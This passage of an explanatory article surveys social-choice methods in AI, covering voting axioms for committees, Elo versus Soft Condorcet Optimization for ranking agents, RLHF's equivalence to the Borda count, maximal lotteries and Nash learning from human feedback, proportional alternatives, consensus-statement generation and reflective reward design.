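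The average treats all 13 axioms as equally important, so the Borda count's low average doesn't make it the best rule. One of the axioms, Dummett's condition, protects minorities. For example, if a group large enough to deserve two seats ranks the same two alternatives on top, both must win. On real data with five alternatives, the single transferable vote never violated this condition, while the Borda count did so in 5% of elections and proportional approval voting in 18%. Another axiom applies when every member of some committee beats every outsider head to head. The rule must then elect that committee, called the Condorcet committee. The Borda count violated this axiom in 5% of elections and the single transferable vote in 16%. The choice of rule therefore depends on whether a group cares more about minorities or majorities.

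Sometimes the Condorcet committee does not satisfy Dummett's condition. Caiata and colleagues give an example with ten voters and five seats. Four voters rank the same two alternatives at the top, so Dummett's condition requires both to win. The other six rank those two at the bottom and agree on five others, which form the Condorcet committee.

Some axioms also overlap. A committee that fails a weak test of representation automatically fails two stronger ones, so a single fault counts three times. The approval-based rules are at a disadvantage because they use only which alternatives are near the top of each ballot, while several axioms depend on the full ranking. A single profile and its winning committee are enough to show a violation of any of the 13 axioms. This excludes independence of irrelevant alternatives and resistance to strategic voting, two properties that the Borda count lacks.

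### AI agents as candidates

AI developers face a similar problem when they test several systems on many tasks and want one overall ranking. In *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023), Lanctot, Larson and colleagues proposed treating each task as a voter and each AI agent as a candidate. Each task's ballot ranks the agents by their performance on that task. This approach, called Voting-as-Evaluation, does not require a common scale for scores such as video game points and arithmetic accuracy.

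The usual alternative is Elo, a rating system designed for chess. It gives each player i a rating rᵢ and predicts that i beats j with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((rⱼ − rᵢ)/400))

Elo gives each player a single number, which cannot represent a cycle, so it rates rock, paper and scissors equally and predicts that each beats the others half the time. Near-copies of an agent can also distort the ratings. In one example, A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 52% of the time, and A beats C 90% of the time. With ten copies of B in the pool, Elo predicts that A beats C only 63% of the time.

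Some voting rules, such as ranked pairs, resist clones and always elect a Condorcet winner when one exists. Lanctot and colleagues favoured maximal lotteries, which have both properties and also reveal cycles. Under every rule, duplicating a task gives it a second vote. Lanctot and colleagues see this as a useful way to give some tasks more weight, but it means that whoever assembles the tests also decides which tasks vote.

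### Soft Condorcet Optimization

They also considered Kemeny-Young, which picks the ranking that has the fewest pairwise disagreements with the ballots. The number of possible rankings grows so fast that checking them all soon becomes impractical. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) puts the number at about 21 trillion for 16 candidates.

Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2024), in *Soft Condorcet Optimization for Ranking of General Agents*, replaced this search with a smooth approximation, which the 2026 paper uses to combine results from different games. Each agent a gets a rating θₐ within fixed limits, and a computer adjusts the ratings to reduce

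L = Σ N(a,b) σ(θ_b − θₐ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x/τ))

The sum runs over all ordered pairs of agents, and N(a,b) is the number of ballots that rank a above b. Each of those ballots adds almost nothing to L if a's rating is far above b's, and almost 1 if it is far below. With a small τ, L is therefore close to the number of pairs on the ballots whose order the ratings contradict. L changes smoothly with the ratings, so a computer can improve them in small steps and update them after each new result.

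The best possible ratings always give a Condorcet winner c the highest rating allowed. For any rival b, the two terms that compare them add up to

N(b,c) + [N(c,b) − N(b,c)] σ(θ_b − θ_c)

The bracket is positive because c beats b, and σ falls as c's rating rises. Raising that rating therefore always reduces L.

Elo has no such guarantee. One of the paper's examples has the same ballot pattern as the five voters choosing a colour. Red wins 7 of its 10 pairwise comparisons, blue 6 and green 2, so Elo puts red first, as the Borda count does. Soft Condorcet Optimization puts blue first. The order blue, red, green contradicts four of the voters' pairwise comparisons, while red, blue, green contradicts five. Elo's penalty for misordering a pair keeps growing as the ratings move apart, while Soft Condorcet Optimization's levels off at 1, so the size of a victory matters less.

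Which candidate should win is as debatable when the candidates are AI agents as when they are colours. Lanctot and colleagues justify choosing the ranking that disagrees least with the ballots on the grounds that it is the most likely to be correct if each ballot is a noisy copy of one correct ranking. That assumption makes sense when agents repeatedly play one kind of game, but there may be no single correct ranking across tasks that test different abilities.

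The small steps can also get stuck before reaching the best ratings. On preference profiles from PrefLib with up to 500 alternatives, the method put an existing Condorcet winner first 92 to 100% of the time, depending on the number of alternatives. With more than 500, it did so only 56% of the time. Its largest test used 31,049 games of Diplomacy, a strategy game for seven players, and measured how well a ranking learned from some games predicted the order of finish in others. At its best point in training, the method misordered an average of 8.10 of the 21 pairs of players in each game, compared with 8.34 for Elo. A variant without the Condorcet guarantee did slightly better, at 8.05.

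Because testing is expensive, in *Active Evaluation of General Agents*, Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2026) compared ranking methods by how quickly they approach the correct ranking. In each round, an algorithm picks a task and two agents, sees their scores and updates its ranking. Ranking by average score works well only when scores mean the same thing on every task. On eight agents playing 57 Atari video games, its average error in finding and ordering the top three was 0.242, compared with 0.033 for Elo and 0.019 for Soft Condorcet Optimization. The order reversed on synthetic data in which rankings were mostly consistent across tasks, with errors of 0.003 for average score, 0.009 for Elo and 0.012 for Soft Condorcet Optimization.

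The Atari result partly reflects how Lanctot and colleagues defined success. The real data came with no correct ranking, so they used the ranking with the fewest pairwise disagreements with the games' ballots. Soft Condorcet Optimization, unlike Elo, is designed to approximate that ranking.

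## 2025 and 2026: Training AI models on preferences that conflict

Voting-as-Evaluation compares finished AI systems, but developers face a similar problem earlier, when they train a language model on the judgements of people who disagree. Since 2025, Larson and her colleagues have studied which voting rule the usual training method follows and what could replace it.

### Why RLHF follows the Borda count

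Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, has three steps. People see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers use these choices to train a reward model, which gives each answer a score r. They then adjust the language model to produce answers with high scores. Most reward models use the Bradley-Terry formula, which is the Elo formula on a different scale. It predicts that a person prefers answer a to answer b with probability

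σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

In 2024, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell proved that the resulting scores put answers in the same order as the Borda count. Maura-Rivero and colleagues repeat the proof in *Jackpot!*. Let p(a,b) be the share of people who prefer a to b. Training looks for the scores that make the observed choices most probable. At the best scores, every answer a satisfies

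Σ σ(r(a) − r(b)) = Σ p(a,b)

where both sums run over all the other answers b. The right side is a's Borda count divided by the number of voters. The left side is larger for answers with higher scores, so the scores and the Borda counts must give the same order.

In the colours example, two of the five voters rank red, green, blue and three rank blue, red, green. The right side is 1.4 for red, 1.2 for blue and 0.4 for green. The best-fitting scores predict that about 58% of people prefer red to blue, although only 40% do. A single score per colour cannot match all three contests, because everyone prefers red to green, but only 60% prefer blue to red, and the same 60% prefer blue to green. The last step of training favours the colour with the highest score, so the language model learns to answer red almost every time.

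The proof assumes unlimited data, gives every pair of answers equal weight, and leaves out the penalty that developers usually add to keep a model close to its original behaviour. How they collect comparisons also matters. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a 2025 result by Xiao and colleagues that RLHF does respect Condorcet winners if a single person labels each comparison.

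Following the Borda count has the advantage of favouring options with broad support, as *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out. The paper suggests that this may be one reason trained models can feel like "the safe average".

### Maximal lotteries and Nash learning

Maura-Rivero and colleagues propose training models to follow a maximal lottery instead. This is a probability distribution over answers that no other distribution beats in expected majority comparisons. It depends only on the margin matrix, which records how many more voters prefer one option to another than the reverse. For the five voters, the margins are:

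| | Against red | Against blue | Against green |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0 | −1 | +5 |
| Blue | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| Green | −5 | −1 | 0 |

The maximal lottery is the equilibrium strategy in a game where two players each name a colour. The first player gains the number of points in the table and the second loses the same number, so the game is zero-sum. The equilibrium strategy never loses on average, and here it is always to name blue. With the cyclic preferences of Ana, Bob and Carla, each colour beats one rival and loses to the other by a single vote, as in rock-paper-scissors. The only strategy that never loses on average is then to name each colour a third of the time.

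Nash learning from human feedback, which Munos and colleagues introduced in 2023, applies this game to language models. It estimates what share of people prefer one answer to another, rather than scoring each answer, and looks for a model that no other model would beat on average in these comparisons. Maura-Rivero and colleagues proved that the solution is the maximal lottery if people who are indifferent between two answers choose at random.

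They tested a variant called Self-Play Preference Optimization. The language model produces a batch of answers, and each answer's reward is the average share of people who prefer it to the others in the batch. While all three colours are equally common, red gets the highest reward, as it does under the Borda count. But green always gets the lowest reward and becomes rarer, so red is compared more often with blue, which most people prefer to red. Once green makes up less than a fifth of the answers, blue gets a higher reward than red.

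### The test with three colours

In the experiment, Maura-Rivero and colleagues asked Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, for its favourite colour. For each simulated population, they generated 2,048 comparisons by repeatedly drawing two colours and one person to choose between them.

| Population | RLHF | Self-play method |
|---|---|---|
| Five voters, three colours | Almost always red | Almost always blue |
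| Same voters, green removed | Almost always blue | Almost always blue |
| Ana, Bob and Carla's cycle | Always green | About a third each |

RLHF's choice of green in the cycle was arbitrary, and another run could have settled on a different colour.

The results match the theory, but the test was easy. It used one prompt with three possible answers. The self-play method looked up the share of people who preferred each colour directly in the data, while RLHF had to learn a reward model. Each pair of colours also had almost 700 simulated judgements, so the test is weak evidence about datasets with only one judgement per pair. Maura-Rivero and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which Nash learning outperformed RLHF at summarising text, but a language model judged those summaries.

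Real prompts have so many possible answers that there may never be one that beats all the others. Maura-Rivero and colleagues suggest aiming for the Smith set, the smallest group of answers whose members all beat every answer outside it. For a request to summarise the French Revolution, this could be several good summaries that people rank differently.

Another remedy may be to keep the reward model and change how it is trained. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* also describes work by Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), who showed that reweighting the Bradley-Terry training objective can make it respect majority preferences in a model with linear rewards.

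### Should the majority get everything?

A maximal lottery always gives the three blue supporters their favourite and never gives the two red supporters theirs. In *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) object that, with two options, both RLHF and Nash learning always choose the one the majority prefers, however small its lead. A tiny shift in opinion can therefore reverse the model's behaviour. They propose that an answer's probability should be at least some positive fraction of the share of people who rank it first.

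Choosing a person at random and giving their favourite answer would achieve exact proportionality, but pairwise comparisons don't always reveal people's favourites. Suppose half of a group ranks red, blue, green and the other half ranks green, blue, red. Every comparison is a tie, and blue is nobody's favourite. Every comparison is also a tie if half ranks blue, red, green and the other half ranks green, red, blue, but then blue is the favourite of half the group. Kim and colleagues therefore work out which shares of people could favour each answer, given the comparisons, and choose probabilities close to those shares. For the five voters, only one set of shares is possible. At most 60% can rank blue first, because only 60% prefer it to red. At most 40% can rank red first, and nobody can rank green first, so the shares must be 60% for blue and 40% for red.

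Proportionality also has drawbacks. If 60% of people prefer blue and 40% prefer red, a model that answers in those proportions gives the average person their favourite 52% of the time, compared with 60% if it always answers blue. A proportional model would also sometimes have to give a dangerous answer if a few people ranked it first. Kim and colleagues' rule ignores second choices. They offer an adjustable version that moves gradually from proportionality towards the Condorcet winner.

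There is also a welfare argument for maximal lotteries. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) compares the best achievable average utility with the average utility each training method delivers in the worst case. In its model, utilities run from 0 to 1, and a person prefers x to y with probability σ(β(u(x) − u(y))). People with strong preferences therefore choose consistently, while those who barely care choose almost at random, so the comparisons contain some information about how strongly people feel.

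For large β, Nash learning's worst-case ratio is about β/2, and no method can guarantee a better one if each person makes only one comparison. With β = 10, average utility could be as low as a fifth of the best possible. RLHF's worst case is at least about twice as bad. If the trained model must also stay close to the original one, RLHF's ratio can grow exponentially with β, while Nash learning's stays at about β/2. These guarantees are about averages, so they don't address the complaint that a minority may get nothing.

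### Whose votes, and are they honest?

A maximal lottery can also depend heavily on who takes part. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which English and Spanish speakers choose among three AI models. English speakers prefer model 1 to 2, 1 to 3 and 2 to 3, each by 80% to 20%. Spanish speakers have the same preferences except that they prefer 3 to 1, which creates a cycle. If 51% of the voters speak English, the maximal lottery always selects model 1. If 49% do, it selects models 1 and 3 with a probability of almost 50% each, although English speakers rank model 3 last.

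Khalaf and colleagues found large differences between language groups in votes from LMArena, a website where people compare AI models' answers. The maximal lottery put all its weight on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was the strongest model overall but did less well with some groups. Their alternative, a robust lottery, maximises the win rate in the least favourable mix of groups, and it divided its weight among four models. This improved results for the worst-served group and made them modestly worse for the best-served groups. The method requires developers to decide in advance which groups count. Khalaf and colleagues tested it for choosing among existing models, not for training one.

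Maximal lotteries also treat people's comparisons as honest. Suppose Bob truly ranks green first, blue second and red last, while Ana and Carla keep their rankings from the cycle. Blue then beats both other colours and gets 100%. If Bob pretends to prefer red to blue, he recreates the cycle, and each colour gets a third. The lie benefits him if he values blue at less than halfway between red and green. Kim and colleagues limit the probability that a group can obtain for its favourite by misreporting, though they do not try to remove every incentive to lie. The limit is 100% only for a group that includes everyone. Maximal lotteries exceed this limit even when everyone is honest, since a 60% majority gets its favourite with 100% probability.

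The same cycle shows the limits of the claim that maximal lotteries satisfy independence of irrelevant alternatives. If Ana, Bob and Carla choose only between red and blue, red gets 100%. Adding green gives red and blue a third each, although nobody has changed their mind about red and blue. Maura-Rivero and colleagues rely on a 2020 theorem by Brandl and Brandt, in which independence concerns how the group compares lotteries. The group prefers whichever lottery between red and blue makes red more likely, whether or not green is available. In this setting, and with some restrictions on how people compare lotteries, maximal lotteries are the only method that treats everyone equally, respects unanimous preferences and satisfies independence. The colour experiment didn't test removing green from a cycle, because it removed green only when blue was the Condorcet winner.

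### Writing a consensus statement

In *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, Blair and Larson (2025) start from people's written opinions instead of pairwise votes. They prompt a language model with each person's opinion to estimate how likely that person would be to write a given text. They build a shared statement one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so every possible statement is a path through a tree of tokens. A person's utility for a statement is the probability that the model assigns to it when prompted with that person's opinion.

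One of their methods chooses a lottery over complete statements that maximises Nash welfare, the product of everyone's expected utilities. If the five voters value only their first choice and blue has probability b, Nash welfare is b³(1 − b)². This is highest when blue has a 60% chance and red 40%, whereas the maximal lottery gives blue 100%. Nash welfare also depends on how strongly voters prefer their first choice. If the three blue supporters valued red half as much as blue, and the other two still valued only red, red would get 80%.

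A lottery that maximises Nash welfare is always in the ex-ante core, which protects groups in proportion to their size. A group with a share s of the people can block a lottery p if there is another lottery q for which

s × uᵢ(q) ≥ uᵢ(p)

for every member i, with at least one member strictly better off. The two red supporters can block a lottery that always picks blue. It gives them nothing, while their 40% share of the probability would give them red 40% of the time. They cannot block the 60–40 lottery, which already gives them that much.

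To generate text from such a lottery, the model picks each token with the probability that the lottery gives to statements continuing that way. Finding the lottery requires listing every possible statement, and Blair and Larson demonstrated the method on a tree with only 81 statements. Grouping tokens into longer blocks makes the tree smaller but may remove the statements that everyone likes best.

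When a group needs a single statement, Blair and Larson look for the one that is best for the least satisfied person. To find it, they use beam search, which keeps the four most promising partial statements at each step, and finite lookahead, which explores a few tokens ahead before choosing the next one. They compared these methods with picking the best of four ordinary drafts and with the Habermas Machine, an AI system that drafts group statements and revises them in response to criticism. The table shows perplexity for the worst-off person, averaged over three topics. Lower is better, and a perplexity of 3 means the text is about as hard for the model to predict as a series of choices among three equally likely tokens.

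| Method | Worst-case perplexity |
|---|---|
| Beam search | 2.87 |
| Finite lookahead | 4.18 |
| Best of four drafts | 6.35 |
| Habermas Machine, prompted version | 9.67 |
| Habermas Machine, original statements | 15.69 |

Perplexity measures how probable a statement is under a model, not whether people approve of it, and it may favour predictable wording. Beam search also had an advantage because it optimised almost the same measure that Blair and Larson used to judge it, with the same model, Llama 3.1 8B. In further tests, Gemma 2 9B wrote the statements. When Gemma also scored them, the best of 50 drafts did better than beam search, averaging 7.43 against 7.84. When Llama scored them, even the best of five drafts did better, at 7.67 against 10.16. GPT-4.1, acting as a judge for each person, also preferred the best of 50 drafts.

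Blair and Larson compared the model's likelihoods with ratings from 42 people, who had each written about abortion and rated five statements. The correlation was weak, though it rose when the model was given more of what each person had written. Blair and Larson recommend using the statements as material for discussion, not as binding decisions.

### Learning one person's values through dialogue

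These methods need an accurate model of each person, but people may not have settled views for a model to learn. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2025) presents a system that helps people work out their preferences in conversation. The user names a value, such as respectfulness, and explains whether varied examples of an AI agent's behaviour show it. A language model then infers which features may matter to the user and suggests others. In an example from *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2024), the agent picks apples on a grid divided into four orchards. The system infers that the user may care whether the agent stays in its own orchard, and suggests picking up rubbish and stealing apples as other features that might count.

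After the user replies, the system asks about the example it finds hardest to classify. A language model then uses the whole conversation to judge new examples, acting as a personal "verbal reward model".

Blair and colleagues tested the system with 21 people who judged respectfulness in the apple game and nine who decided what a self-driving car should do in moral dilemmas. They compared it with a similar system that collected explanations without the reflective dialogue, and with small neural networks trained on 30 labelled examples per person.

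| Method | Apple game | Car dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| Reflective dialogue | 68% | 65% |
| Explanations without dialogue | 59% | 53% |
| Separate network for each person | 59% | 79% |
| One network for everyone | 48% | 77% |

The figures measure how often each method matched a person's own judgements, adjusted in the apple game because one label was more common. Participants disagreed more about respectfulness than about the car dilemmas. A single network for everyone did no better than chance on respectfulness, while both kinds of network beat the dialogue on the car dilemmas. The dialogue needed far fewer examples than the networks, four in the apple game and six in the car study.

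All the participants came from the University of Waterloo, and the second study was too small to measure the improvement precisely. Several people in the apple game changed their definition of respect after reading the system's suggestions. Blair and colleagues consider this useful reflection, but it also means the system can influence the values it is meant to learn.

### Training in repeated rounds

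AI models increasingly learn from text that earlier models produced. In *The Alignment Game* (2025), Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri, Larson and Golab treat this as a repeated contest between a model's owner and the public. The owner selects some of the model's outputs to train the next version. The public then selects some of the new outputs by sharing or upvoting them, and these join the training data. Both sides select by the Bradley-Terry formula, so the more they like an output, the more likely they are to select it.

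According to the theorems, if some outputs are favourites of both sides, eventually only those survive. If there are none, the owner's favourites survive and the public's preferences decide among them. For example, if the owner likes red and green equally, and the public ranks blue first, green second and red last, the model ends up producing only green. Neither side can do better by misreporting its preferences, but the owner always gets one of its favourites and the public may not.

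Falahati and colleagues also proved that when the two sides have different favourites, no process of this kind can simultaneously preserve the favourites that belong to only one side, give both sides equal influence, and reach the same result from any starting data.

Their simulations broadly followed the predictions. In one, the language model GPT-2 produced sentences, and the owner and the public selected them by length. When both wanted four words, the model converged on four within ten rounds. The evidence for conflicting preferences is less clear, because the paper gives two different sets of target lengths. The theory also has a gap, because the equation that Falahati and colleagues say they analyse passes only the owner's selection to the next model. It does not explain how the public gains the influence that the theorems describe. They acknowledge that real systems involve more than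 two parties, whose preferences may change in response to the models' output.
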